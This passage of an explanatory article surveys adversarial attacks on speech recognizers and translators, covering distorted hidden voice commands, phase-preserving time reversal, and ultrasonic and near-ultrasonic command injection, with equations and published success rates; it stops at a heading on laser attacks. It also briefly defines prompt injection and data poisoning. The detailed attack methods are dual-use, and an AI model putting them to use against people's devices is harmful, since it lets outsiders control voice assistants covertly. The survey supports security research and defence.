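# Adversarial attacks on speech recognition and machine translation

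## How speech recognizers and translators work, and what an attacker can change

A speech recognizer turns recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, dictation software and automatic captions depend on one. Neural machine translation uses a neural network to turn a sentence in one language into a sentence in another, producing it piece by piece. An attacker can make either kind of system go wrong by altering its input. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) surveys experiments in which attackers distorted spoken commands so that Google Now, an early Google voice assistant, still recognized them but human listeners could make out almost nothing. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023), Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues slightly altered source sentences and got a word they had chosen into the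 translations of more than 75% of them.

In both attacks, the attacker supplied an ordinary kind of input, a sound or a sentence, and the system processed it as usual. Neither attack involved breaking into a computer. Following one command through the system makes it easier to see why such inputs exist.

### From air pressure to acoustic features

When someone says "turn off the kitchen light" to a device, its microphone converts changes in air pressure into an electric signal, which the device measures at fixed intervals. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* gives 16,000 measurements (samples) a second as a common rate for microphone speech. Each sample is usually rounded to a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, so the smallest change an attacker can make to a stored recording is one unit.

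A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, so audio sampled 16,000 times a second can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, points out that humans can hear up to about 20,000 Hz. Some of the sound a person in the room hears therefore never reaches the recognizer.

Most recognizers cut the recording into short overlapping slices and reduce each slice to a short list of numbers, its acoustic features, rather than working on the samples directly. The classic features are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). *Feature extraction*, from the documentation of the widely used speech recognition toolkit Kaldi, gives typical settings of 25 milliseconds per slice, with a new slice starting every 10 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples a second, a 25-millisecond slice holds 400 samples.

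A Fourier transform rewrites those 400 samples as a sum of waves at about 200 frequencies, spaced 40 Hz apart. Each wave has a strength and a phase (where in its cycle it starts), and the recipe keeps only the strength. It then pools the strengths into overlapping bands, 23 in Kaldi's example, spaced to imitate human hearing. The spacing follows the mel scale, which gives a frequency of f Hz the value 1127 · ln(1 + f/700). The range from 0 to 1,000 Hz covers 1,000 mels and the range from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz only about 138, so the description is about seven times finer in the lower range. Finally, the recipe takes logarithms, because perceived loudness grows much more slowly than physical intensity, and applies a cosine transform, commonly keeping 13 of the resulting coefficients.

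These steps reduce each slice from 400 samples to 13 coefficients. Because the slices overlap, it is fairer to compare whole seconds, in which 16,000 samples become 1,300 coefficients. Many different sounds must therefore produce the same coefficients, partly because the recognizer discards phase. The Fourier transform gives each frequency a pair of numbers, a and b, and the recognizer keeps only the strength, √(a² + b²). The pairs (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0) belong to different waveforms, but the recognizer gets the same value, 5, for all three.

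Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) built a family of attacks on this fact in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*. They call the Fourier transform itself many-to-one, which is slightly imprecise, because the transform can be inverted to recover the waveform exactly. The information is lost when feature extraction discards the phase. This doesn't affect their central point, which is that a better network will not separate two sounds with nearly the same features.

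It is less clear how far this carries over to newer recognizers, since the 13-number bottleneck is particular to one large family. Whisper, OpenAI's recognizer, keeps 128 band values per slice, or 12,800 numbers a second. That is not many fewer than the samples it started from, though the phase is still lost. HuBERT, a speech model that learns from unlabelled recordings, takes the raw waveform and learns its own features.

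### From features to text

The network now has a list of numbers for every slice and must produce a much shorter output. A word in natural conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds on average, or 25 slices (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026), and nothing in the recording marks where one letter stops and the next begins. Two designs address these problems.

In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network gives every slice one label, either a letter or a special blank. A fixed rule then merges adjacent repeated labels and then deletes the blanks. A double letter therefore needs a blank between its two copies. For example, d-i-n-n-n-e-r-r becomes "diner", while d-i-n-n-(blank)-n-e-r-r becomes "dinner".

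Many label sequences can produce the same text, and the probability of a text is the sum of their probabilities. For example, if two slices each have probability 0.4 for the letter "a" and 0.6 for the blank, the most likely single sequence is blank-blank, at 0.36, which produces no text. But three sequences produce "a" (a-a, a-blank and blank-a), with probabilities of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24, for a total of 0.64. An attacker who wants a particular sentence therefore has many label sequences to aim for and doesn't have to decide in advance which slice should carry which letter.

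The encoder-decoder design has no label per slice. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the whole input into an internal representation. Another, the decoder, produces the text token by token, a token being a letter, a word or a piece of a word. The probability of each token depends on the input and on every token already produced:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) · p(y₂ | y₁, X) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

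An early token therefore affects every token after it. The textbook's chapter *Machine Translation* gives an invented example with a two-word vocabulary. "Yes" is the more likely first word, with probability 0.5, but its most likely continuation has probability 0.4, giving a combined probability of 0.20. "Ok" has probability 0.4 as the first word and is followed by another "ok" with probability 0.7, giving 0.28. Choosing the most likely token at each step misses the most likely sentence here, so systems usually keep several candidates and compare them as they grow. This is called beam search.

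Whisper and the standard neural translator are both encoder-decoders, but Whisper takes sound as input and the translator takes text. Given "The green witch arrived", the translator's decoder produces "llegó", "la", "bruja" and "verde" one at a time, and at each step it has access to the whole English sentence and the Spanish so far. The tokens are often fragments of words. One Google system split the input word "feud" into "fe" and "ud".

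In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that existing techniques for attacking end-to-end speech recognizers are ineffective against the speech translators they studied, because those translators predict their output token by token. They had to devise other techniques.

Speech translation systems are either cascaded or end-to-end. A cascaded system passes a recognizer's transcript to a translator, so any error in the transcript carries over into the translator's source text. An end-to-end system uses a single network to turn speech in one language into text in another, without producing a transcript in between. (Some authors also use "end-to-end" in an unrelated sense, for recognizers that skip the hand-designed features.) The ordinary voice assistant is also a cascade, in which a recognizer produces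 text and other software acts on it. That software receives only the text, so it cannot detect that the words "unlock the door" came from a hiss unless the device separately checks the speaker's voice.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model produce a wrong output. The change is called the perturbation, and the harmless recording, song or text that hides it is called the carrier. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a specific output chosen beforehand, while in an untargeted attack any error is enough.

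For sound, the standard way of finding a perturbation is an optimization. Write x for the recording, δ for the perturbation, f for the recognizer and y for the text the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the δ that makes

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + c · ‖δ‖

as small as possible. Here ℓ measures how far the recognizer's output is from y, ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and c sets how much size counts. For an untargeted attack, y is the correct text and the attacker pushes ℓ up. The procedure is almost the same as training. A developer holds the recordings fixed and adjusts the network's parameters step by step, following the gradient (the direction in which the error falls fastest). An attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the recording. As Abdullah and colleagues remark in their survey, whatever makes neural networks easy to train also makes them easy to attack.

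The penalty on the size of the perturbation suits attacks in which the result should still sound like the carrier. *SirenAttack* (2019) includes that requirement in its definition of adversarial audio. The distorted commands used against Google Now, by contrast, could be audible as noise, as long as listeners heard no words in them.

The term "targeted" is used less consistently for translation. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018) uses it only for attacks that insert a chosen word into the translation, and calls attacks that remove a word "controlled". *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) calls both targeted, but argues that inserting one keyword may not change the translation's overall meaning. Its own attack tries to change the category that a text classifier assigns to the whole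 translation. All of these goals are weaker than that of a targeted attack on a recognizer, where the attacker usually chooses the entire transcript.

Two other kinds of attack don't require this optimization of a single input. In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the user only wanted a model to process, such as a web page to summarize, and the model follows them. Prompt injection works only on models that follow instructions, such as language models, including newer ones that take sound directly as input.

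### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, so the attack depends heavily on what the model returns. *SirenAttack* assumes that the service returns a confidence value for each possible answer. An attacker can then estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the confidence values change. The attacker in *Catch Me If You Can* (2021) gets only the transcript, which is less informative because many small changes to the input don't alter it.

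Attacks also differ in how much of the utterance the attacker has heard, which is how *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) classifies them. An attacker with a finished recording has heard all of it. A universal perturbation is one fixed sound meant to work on any speech, so the attacker doesn't need to hear any of the utterance. Someone who interferes with live speech knows only the words already spoken, and must commit to a perturbation before hearing the rest.

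A black-box attacker can also build the attack on their own model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on another model. This often succeeds with images. Abdullah and colleagues tested it for speech in a 2020 survey and found that gradient-based attacks almost never transferred, even between two copies of one recognizer trained with the same data splits, settings and initial random seeds. The same group's 2019 attacks on the feature step worked on all 12 models they tried, 7 of them proprietary. These results are compatible because a perturbation fitted to the quirks of one network need not suit another, whereas a sound that exploits a method of computing features should work on any model that uses the same method or a similar one. The 2020 finding, though, describes the recognizers and attacks of that time.

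### How researchers measure the damage

Signal-to-noise ratio states how much stronger the original sound is than the perturbation, in decibels:

10 · log₁₀(energy of the original ÷ energy of the perturbation)

At a ratio of 20 dB, the original audio has 100 times the energy of the perturbation. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the perturbation has one tenth of the amplitude. If the speech swings by around 3,000 units, the perturbation swings by around 300. Changing every sample by one unit would give a ratio of about 70 dB. A higher ratio means a quieter attack, but it is only a rough guide to what people notice, partly because a loud sound can hide a quieter one close to it (auditory masking) and the ratio doesn't account for where the perturbation falls.

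Word error rate is the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. If "turn off the kitchen light" is transcribed as "turn on the kitchen lights please", two substitutions and one insertion in five spoken words give a rate of 60%. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack on live speech, at 20 dB, raised the victim model's word error rate from about 2% to 35.6%. Such an average suits untargeted attacks but is of little use for targeted ones, because a transcript of "turn on the kitchen light" has an error rate of only 20% yet reverses the speaker's request.

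BLEU, the traditional score for translations, has a similar weakness. It measures how many of a translation's word sequences, from single words up to runs of four, also occur in a human reference translation. If the reference is "the green witch arrived early" and the output is "the green witch arrived late", four of five single words match, three of four pairs, two of three triples and one of two runs of four. BLEU multiplies these fractions, which gives 0.2, and takes the fourth root, about 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale of 100. This score is high even though the one wrong word reverses the meaning. BLEU also penalizes output that is too short, and researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set.

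For targeted attacks, researchers therefore report a success rate, which depends on how they define success. In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual experimental settings largely overestimate the results of these attacks. This is a reason for caution about the 75% success rate that Sadrizadeh and colleagues reported a year earlier.

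### Why sound and text differ for an attacker

A second of speech contains 16,000 numbers, each with 65,536 possible values, and an attacker can raise or lower each one by a few units. The attacker uses the gradient to choose which way to move each number. Thousands of these changes, each too small to notice on its own, can together change the transcript.

An attacker can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "witch" to "wizard", for example. The translator does convert each token into a list of numbers (its embedding), and the attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers, but following it leads to points that correspond to no token. Sadrizadeh and colleagues handle this with gradient projection, taking a step among the embeddings and then returning to ones that belong to actual tokens. The attacker still has to substitute tokens, and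 anyone who reads the source sentence can see the substitutions. The change in meaning or spelling has to stay small, and both are harder to measure than loudness.

Text gives the attacker one advantage, because a sentence sent to a translator arrives exactly as typed. When a sound is played into a room, the loudspeaker, echoes and microphone each alter its waveform by far more than one unit before a recognizer processes it.

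## Spoken commands distorted until people cannot understand them

A speech recognizer discards most of the sound it receives before it searches for words, so a command can lose a lot of detail and still work. In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues introduced distorted commands that exploit this and that Google Now accepted. They tried to remove the detail that people need to understand a command while keeping the detail that the recognizer needs. The paper's title is a phrase that Google Now often transcribed as "OK Google", the words that activate it.

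### Rebuilding a command from its acoustic features

In feature inversion, the attacker computes the MFCCs of an ordinary recording, using settings that lose more detail than usual, then works back from those acoustic features to a waveform. Some steps are easy to undo, such as the logarithm, which exponentiation cancels. Pooling is harder because if a band has a total strength of 10, the features don't show whether one frequency supplied all of it or several shared it. They also lack the phases and any changes within a slice. The inversion fills these gaps with noise. The recognizer loses little, since it would have discarded the missing detail anyway, but a person hears something close to gibberish, which several listeners described as breathing.

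Vaidya and colleagues tried five commands, including "OK Google" and instructions to make a phone call and send a text message. Two of the researchers each listened to around 500 distorted versions, and together they chose 105. They then used feedback from paid online listeners to find the hardest to understand. A Samsung phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeakers, in a quiet room, carried out every command they selected.

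To measure understanding, the researchers asked online listeners to write down what they heard, then compared the transcripts with the command phoneme by phoneme (phonemes are the distinct sounds that make up words). The score, like a word error rate, is the number of errors divided by the number of phonemes in the command. More than 95% of listeners made no errors on the clear recording of "OK Google". On the distorted version the median score was 1, so the typical listener made as many errors as the command has phonemes. People wrote "cookie coo coo", "ok cocoa" and "i hate you all".

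Longer commands were harder to disguise. Most people who heard the distorted phone-call command wrote down a phone number, often nearly the right one, and many recognized the text-message command as an instruction to send a text. Vaidya and colleagues attribute this to the commands' length and the clues in their context. The difficulty is a problem for an attacker because "OK Google" only activates the assistant, and a longer command has to follow before the phone does anything harmful.

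### Searching without knowledge of the recognizer

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) was a later, larger study whose eight authors included all four from *Cocaine Noodles*. It repeated the attack under harder conditions and also developed a white-box version.

In the black-box attack, the attacker distorts a command by feature inversion and submits it to the recognizer. If the recognizer gets it wrong, the attacker restores some detail and tries again. If the recognizer gets it right, a person listens to it. If the person can understand the command, the attacker removes more detail and repeats the process. If the person can't, the command is ready to use. The attacker does all of this in advance, so the victim doesn't hear the failed attempts.

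Carlini and colleagues tested three phrases on a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both using Google's recognizer. The phones lay in a conference room about three metres from the loudspeakers playing the commands, while ceiling speakers played recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause. The commands reached the phones at about 88 dB and the background noise at 73 dB, a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB. The ratio here compares the command with the room noise, not a carrier with a perturbation. The phones stopped detecting speech when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away or the ratio fell below 5 dB.

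For the listening test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, transcribed the recordings. No worker heard both the clear and the distorted version of the same phrase. Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcript meant the same as the command, without knowing which version the worker had heard. The workers could replay the audio and earned a bonus for correct answers, so they probably understood more than someone who hears a strange noise once.

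| Phrase | Phones, clear | Phones, distorted | Listeners, clear | Listeners, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% (36 of 40) | 95% (38 of 40) | 89% (356 of 400) | 22% (86 of 376) |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% (30 of 40) | 45% (18 of 40) | 69% (315 of 456) | 24% (109 of 444) |
| "Call 911" | 90% (36 of 40) | 40% (16 of 40) | 87% (283 of 324) | 94% (246 of 260) |

The attack clearly worked for "OK Google", where distortion did not reduce the phones' recognition of the command but cut human understanding to about a quarter of its former level. For "turn on airplane mode", the gap between phones and people is smaller and depends on how human understanding is measured. When Carlini and colleagues instead counted listeners as successful if they got at least half the phonemes right, 47% succeeded on the distorted version.

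The distortion failed to hide "call 911" from people. Listeners understood the distorted version slightly more often than the clear one, and more than twice as often as the phones recognized it. The researchers had listened to it themselves and believed nobody would understand it. They mention priming, in which knowing a phrase in advance makes it easier to hear. But priming should have made the distorted command sound clearer to them, so it doesn't explain their mistake by itself, unless they overcorrected for it. They also suggest that American listeners know "call 911" so well that they were ready to hear it.

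An attacker therefore can't judge by listening whether a command is unintelligible to others, and needs fresh listeners for each command, whom Carlini and colleagues say any attacker could hire. If familiarity is the explanation, the same amount of distortion can hide one phrase and leave another easy to understand, so the success rate for one command is a poor predictor of the rate for another.

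### Using knowledge of the recognizer's internals

For the white-box attack, Carlini and colleagues chose CMU Sphinx, an open-source recognizer of an older type that uses statistical models and no neural network. Sphinx describes each slice of sound by 39 numbers: 13 MFCCs, their rates of change, and the rates at which those change in turn. It divides each phoneme into a beginning, a middle and an end, called states, and stores typical values of the 39 numbers for each state. In simplified form, it measures how badly a slice y fits a state by

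Σⱼ (yⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²

where μⱼ is the state's average for the j-th number and σⱼ is the usual spread around it. (The real model keeps eight sets of averages for each state.) Sphinx then looks for the sequence of states that fits the whole recording best and reads the words off that sequence.

When the researchers used the exact feature calculation only to rebuild a recorded command more precisely, the results were no better than those of the black-box attack. They improved on this by aiming for the stored averages instead of a recording. A sound can match these averages without resembling anyone's voice. They also shortened the phonemes, trying to use only four slices for each where normal speech might use a dozen. This hardly affects Sphinx, which lets a state last for any number of slices, but people are sensitive to how long speech sounds last. The command "okay google, take a picture"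 took 101 slices, or about one second.

The first versions worked as files but failed when played over the air, partly because the waveforms had spikes that a loudspeaker can't reproduce. The researchers therefore included the loudspeaker and microphone in the optimization. They repeatedly played the sound, recorded it, compared its features with the target and corrected the difference. Producing the picture command took 32 hours, and the result was fitted to one loudspeaker. Sphinx recognized it in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away in a room with almost no background noise. All 100 plays used the same recording, so the result doesn't show how well a range of commands would work.

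Listeners found these attack commands much harder to understand than the earlier ones. They got the meaning right in 230 of 310 transcripts of ordinary speech (74%), but in only 1 of 377 transcripts of the attack commands. Three quarters of the attack transcripts shared no words with the command. By a looser measure, which required only half the phonemes to be right, 10% of listeners understood the command.

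Carlini and colleagues also tested whether people recognized the sound as speech. They placed a hidden command between two ordinary spoken phrases and asked workers to transcribe the recording. Only 24% tried to transcribe the middle part. This result is better evidence for the attack than the transcripts alone, because a victim who hears speech may become suspicious even without understanding it. In later experiments with other listening tasks, however, people understood more of such sounds than these tests had shown.

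### Reversing short pieces of a recording

The white-box attack was slow and specific to one recognizer. The 2019 attacks by Abdullah and colleagues avoid both problems by altering the waveform directly, with operations that take a fraction of a second and require no knowledge of the model. The most successful attack cuts a recording into very short pieces and reverses each piece, but keeps the pieces in their original order. The sudden jumps where the pieces meet make the speech sound noisy to people.

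The recognizer tolerates this because reversal doesn't change the magnitude spectrum, the list of strengths that feature extraction keeps. Take a piece with N samples, x₀ to x₍N−1₎. Its Fourier transform at frequency number k is

X(k) = Σₙ xₙ · e^(−2πikn/N)

Reversing the samples and rearranging the sum gives

Y(k) = e^(2πik/N) · X*(k)

where X*(k) is X(k) with the sign of its imaginary part flipped. Neither the flip nor the factor in front changes the size of the number, so |Y(k)| = |X(k)| at every frequency. For example, the samples 3, 1, 0, 0 give the pair (3, −1) at the lowest frequency above zero, and the reversed samples 0, 0, 1, 3 give (−1, 3). Both have strength √10. Only the phase has changed.

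This result is exact only if the recognizer analyzes the same piece that the attacker reversed. The most distorted recordings that still worked used pieces of about 1 to 3.4 milliseconds. A typical analysis slice lasts 20 milliseconds or more, so it contains several reversed pieces. The waves in neighbouring pieces no longer join up as they did, which changes the spectrum of the whole slice somewhat. A piece of 1 millisecond can only separate frequencies about 1,000 Hz apart, so reversing it can blur the spectrum over roughly that range. For a piece of 3.4 milliseconds, the range is about 300 Hz. Abdullah and colleagues call the features of attacked and normal speech "virtually identical", which is too strong. They found that shorter pieces sounded worse and that no recognizer correctly transcribed a recording with pieces shorter than 1 millisecond, which fits this blurring.

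They tried three other operations, alone or in combination. The first randomizes the phase of each frequency but keeps its strength. It worked less often than reversal, because the attacker doesn't know how the recognizer divides up the sound for its own Fourier transform. The second adds loud tones that people can hear but that the recognizer filters out because their frequencies are too high. The third speeds up the speech.

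Ten of the 12 systems that accepted the distorted recordings were speech recognizers, which transcribed the phrases correctly. The other two were speaker-identification services, which attributed the recordings to the original speakers. The 12 included services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The researchers made many versions of each phrase and kept the worst-sounding one that a system still accepted, so the perfect score means that every phrase had at least one working version. One recognizer couldn't handle the command phrases to begin with, so the researchers tested it on sentences from its training data instead.

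Carlini and colleagues had left open whether a hidden command could also pass a check of the speaker's voice. The speaker-identification result shows that it could, if the attacker had a recording of that person to distort. For the service that checks a set phrase, the recording had to contain that phrase.

Abdullah and colleagues also played the most distorted versions through a loudspeaker to a microphone about 30 centimetres away. Five commercial recognizers transcribed 16 of 20 recordings perfectly. A neural recognizer built with Kaldi failed on all of its first recordings and succeeded only with less distorted ones. The researchers attribute this to a lack of noisy speech in its training data.

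The study's weak point is that Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test. They argued that online tests like Carlini's do not control enough factors, such as the listeners' age, first language and headphones, and that a small test of their own would provide only anecdotes. Instead, they relied on published research about hearing and on their own judgement of which recordings sounded worst. The failure of "call 911" shows how unreliable such judgement can be. On their page of sample recordings, Abdullah and colleagues warn that anyone who knows the text will understand the audio at once.

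### Audible noise and newer recognizers

People nearby can hear all of these attacks. Vaidya and colleagues assume that people nearly always ignore odd electronic noises. Neither they nor Carlini and colleagues played a hidden command near someone who wasn't expecting one, so it is unknown whether the victim would look at the phone.

The recognizers are also old. Sphinx was already a traditional design in 2016, and Carlini and colleagues left extending their white-box attack to neural networks for future work. Abdullah and colleagues did test neural recognizers, including Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which they present as free of predefined signal processing. But they also describe its input as spectrograms, which record the strength of each frequency over time and already lack phase. Fooling DeepSpeech with reversed audio therefore doesn't show that reversal would also fool a network that works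 on the raw waveform.

There appears to be no published test of these noise-like commands on Whisper or other current recognizers. The closest evidence comes from studies of distorted speech that were not about attacks. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) tested several types of neural recognizer, including transformers, the type of network behind Whisper. People understand speech reversed in short pieces perfectly when the pieces last 5 to 50 milliseconds and progressively less when they are longer, and the recognizers followed this pattern closely. Shuffling the samples within each piece, which unlike reversal alters the local spectrum, made the recognizers fail once the pieces reached about 2 milliseconds. Abdullah's reversed recordings still worked at that length. The two studies used different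 systems, but the contrast supports the explanation that the recognizers depend on the magnitude spectrum.

Ng and Lee (2021), in *Data Augmentation with Locally-time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition*, got a result less favourable to the attacker. With reversed pieces of 5 to 20 milliseconds, their neural recognizers made the most errors at 5 milliseconds, which they suggest is due to the extra noise at the joins. They add that the effect of pieces shorter than 20 milliseconds is poorly understood. Neither study tested the 1 to 3.4 millisecond pieces that Abdullah and colleagues used for their most distorted recordings.

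Whisper also discards phase, so reversal could still work against it. It is harder to predict whether feature inversion would work, because that depends on how much detail a recognizer needs to identify a command, and Whisper's 128 values per slice are only an upper limit on the detail it uses. A better recognizer wouldn't necessarily be harder to attack. If Kaldi's network rejected the harshest recordings because it was trained on too little noisy speech, a recognizer that handles bad audio better might accept them.

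## Commands sent by ultrasound and by light

An attacker can avoid the audible noise of a distorted command by sending the command as ultrasound or light, which people can't hear but the microphone converts into a speech signal. The recognizer then correctly transcribes the command in that signal. The attack depends mostly on the microphone and its circuits rather than on fooling the model, so a more accurate recognizer doesn't stop it.

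### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

Ultrasound is sound above about 20 kHz (20,000 Hz), the upper limit of human hearing. A phone should ignore it, since a low-pass filter removes such high frequencies before the device samples the sound. But the sound passes through the microphone and an amplifier before it reaches the filter, and neither is perfectly linear. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model the output for an incoming sound s(t) as

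A · s(t) + B · s(t)²

In an ideal microphone, B would be zero. In a real one it is small, but the squared term creates frequencies that the incoming sound doesn't contain. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, give the example of two tones at 38 and 40 kHz. Squaring their sum multiplies one cosine by the other, and 2 · cos(a) · cos(b) = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b). The output therefore contains a tone at 78 kHz, which the filter removes, and one at 2 kHz, which it lets through. People in the room can't hear the 2 kHz tone because it exists only inside the device.

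To send a command, the attacker varies the strength of one ultrasonic tone in step with the command's waveform m(t), as an AM radio station does. If the tone has frequency f, the transmitted sound is

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

Because cos²(x) = ½(1 + cos(2x)), its square is

s(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² · cos(4πft)

The second part lies around the frequency 2f. The filter removes it, along with the original ultrasound A · s(t). Apart from the factor B, what remains is

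½(1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²)

The constant carries no sound, m(t) is the command, and m(t)² is distortion. If m(t) is a single tone with amplitude M, the recovered tone also has amplitude M and the distortion has amplitude M²/4. M is at most 1, so the command has at least 16 times the energy of the distortion. This is only a rough guide for speech, which mixes many tones. Zhang and colleagues measured the distortion of the word "Hey" by comparing its MFCCs before and after transmission. The difference score was 3.1 for ordinary playback and 7.6 for ultrasound, and recognizers typically accept scores below 8.

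People hear nothing as long as every frequency in the air stays above their hearing range. If a command with frequencies up to 6 kHz is transmitted on a carrier of f kHz, the sound spans f − 6 to f + 6 kHz, so f has to be above 26 kHz. Even then, the loudspeaker can make the attack audible. Its response also has a squared term, which at high power produces an audible copy of the command before the sound reaches the microphone. Several ultrasonic sources playing at once can also create audible by-products in the air, according to the survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019).

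The squared term also limits the range. In open space, doubling the distance halves a sound's amplitude. The recovered command is proportional to the square of that amplitude, so it falls to a quarter, a loss of 12 dB compared with 6 dB for ordinary speech. Air also absorbs ultrasound, which reduces the range further.

### DolphinAttack

Zhang and colleagues tried their attack on 16 products, including phones, watches, computers, a smart speaker and a car, with seven speech recognition systems. They ran separate tests of activation, in which the ultrasound had to wake the assistant, and recognition, in which someone woke the assistant by hand and the ultrasound supplied only the command. A trial succeeded only if the system got every word right. The ultrasound was powerful, at 125 dB measured 10 centimetres from the loudspeaker, and the laboratory was fairly quiet, at 55 dB.

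Nearly every combination worked, but the greatest distance varied enormously:

| Device | Assistant | Recognition | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | S Voice | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Nexus 5X | Google Now | 6 cm | 11 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | failed | 2 cm |

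Four of these devices used Siri, so the differences between them probably come mostly from their microphones, amplifiers and filters. The software also had some influence, since on one iPhone SE, Siri recognized the command from 30 centimetres, while Google Chrome's voice search recognized it from only 16.

Noise weakened the attack, especially for longer commands. In simulated street noise of 75 to 85 dB, an Apple Watch responded to "Hey Siri" in 90% of trials but recognized "turn on airplane mode" in only 30%. In simulated café noise, it recognized the longer command in 80% of trials.

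Siri is supposed to wake only for its owner's voice. Zhang and colleagues trained an iPhone 4s on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 other synthetic voices, of which 35 (39%) activated it. This rate may not apply to a phone trained on a person's voice. After activation, the phone did not check whose voice it heard, and it accepted a phone-call command in all 89 voices.

### Longer range, table tops and ordinary loudspeakers

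In parallel work, Song and Mittal reported in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) 100% success against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. Roy and colleagues, whose 2018 paper has the same main title, say the earlier attack gained range by becoming partly audible.

Roy and colleagues set out to overcome this trade-off. To reach an Echo from 7.6 metres rather than 1.65, a single loudspeaker would need roughly 4.6 times the amplitude, even ignoring absorption by the air. The audible leakage would become about 21 times stronger, because it grows with the square of the amplitude. They therefore divided the signal among many loudspeakers. If one plays only the plain tone cos(2πft) and another plays only m(t) · cos(2πft), neither leaks m(t) itself, because that term arises when the two sounds meet and are squared together in the victim's microphone.

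The second loudspeaker still leaks m(t)². Roy and colleagues reduced this leakage by splitting the command into narrow frequency bands and playing each band through its own loudspeaker. Squaring a band between 1,000 and 1,040 Hz produces difference frequencies of at most 40 Hz, where human hearing is poor, but also sum frequencies around 2,000 Hz, where hearing is good. Narrow bands therefore don't guarantee silence by themselves, but each loudspeaker leaks less because it carries only a little of the command's energy. They chose the bands so that the calculated total leakage stayed below the threshold of hearing at every frequency.

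Ultrasound from 61 small loudspeakers controlled an Amazon Echo, Siri on an iPhone and Samsung devices from 25 feet (7.6 metres). The attack also worked from outside a house with open windows but failed when the doors and windows were closed. The researchers suspect that more power would overcome this, but ask whether such powerful ultrasound would become audible through nonlinearity in the human ear.

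In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent the modulated ultrasound almost entirely through a table instead of the air. They fixed a small vibrating element to the underside of the table, and the microphone of a phone lying on top recovered the command in the way derived above. Depending on a solid plate's material and thickness, different frequencies can travel through it at different speeds, which smears the signal. Yan and colleagues chose a type of wave that moves the surface mainly up and down, so that it reaches the phone efficiently.

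The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones and through three of four kinds of table: metal, glass and fibreboard. On metal it reached 30 feet (about 9 metres), the longest table the researchers could find. Objects on the table didn't block it, and the phone could face in any direction. A hidden microphone picked up the assistant's replies at a volume too low for people to notice easily. The researchers used it to capture a passcode that a phone read out from a text message. However, the attacker must first get into the room and hide equipment under the right table.

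Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, removed the need for special equipment near the victim. Their signal lies between 16 and 22 kHz, which ordinary loudspeakers can play, so a video, an app or a web page can deliver it. This range is only 6 kHz wide, but normal amplitude modulation would need 12 kHz for a 6 kHz command because it produces two mirror-image bands, one on each side of the carrier tone. Xia and colleagues send only one band, which contains all the information and just fits.

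In one version of the attack, a device's loudspeaker plays the command to its own microphone. Many assistants mute or lower the loudspeaker once they detect the activation phrase, so the command has to arrive in the short time before that happens. In the other version, one device plays the command to another nearby, such as a computer playing a web page to a smart speaker. Xia and colleagues give a maximum distance of 4.6 metres. They tried 17 devices with mixed success, according to TechSpot's *New ultrasonic attacks can issue malicious commands to voice assistants*. In *NUANCE*, McKee and Noever (2023) separately tested Amazon's Alexa with fifty near-ultrasonic recordings and found 58% success for processed commands, against 100% for unprocessed ones.

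Some people may be able to hear these signals. Xia and colleagues treat anything above 16 kHz as inaudible, while Zhang and colleagues avoided 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear it. Zhang and colleagues also expected frequencies below 20 kHz to fail, since the device's filter would let them through together with the recovered command. Xia's results show that this doesn't always prevent the attack from working, possibly because a recognizer working at 16,000 samples a second discards everything above 8 kHz.

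### Commands sent by laser

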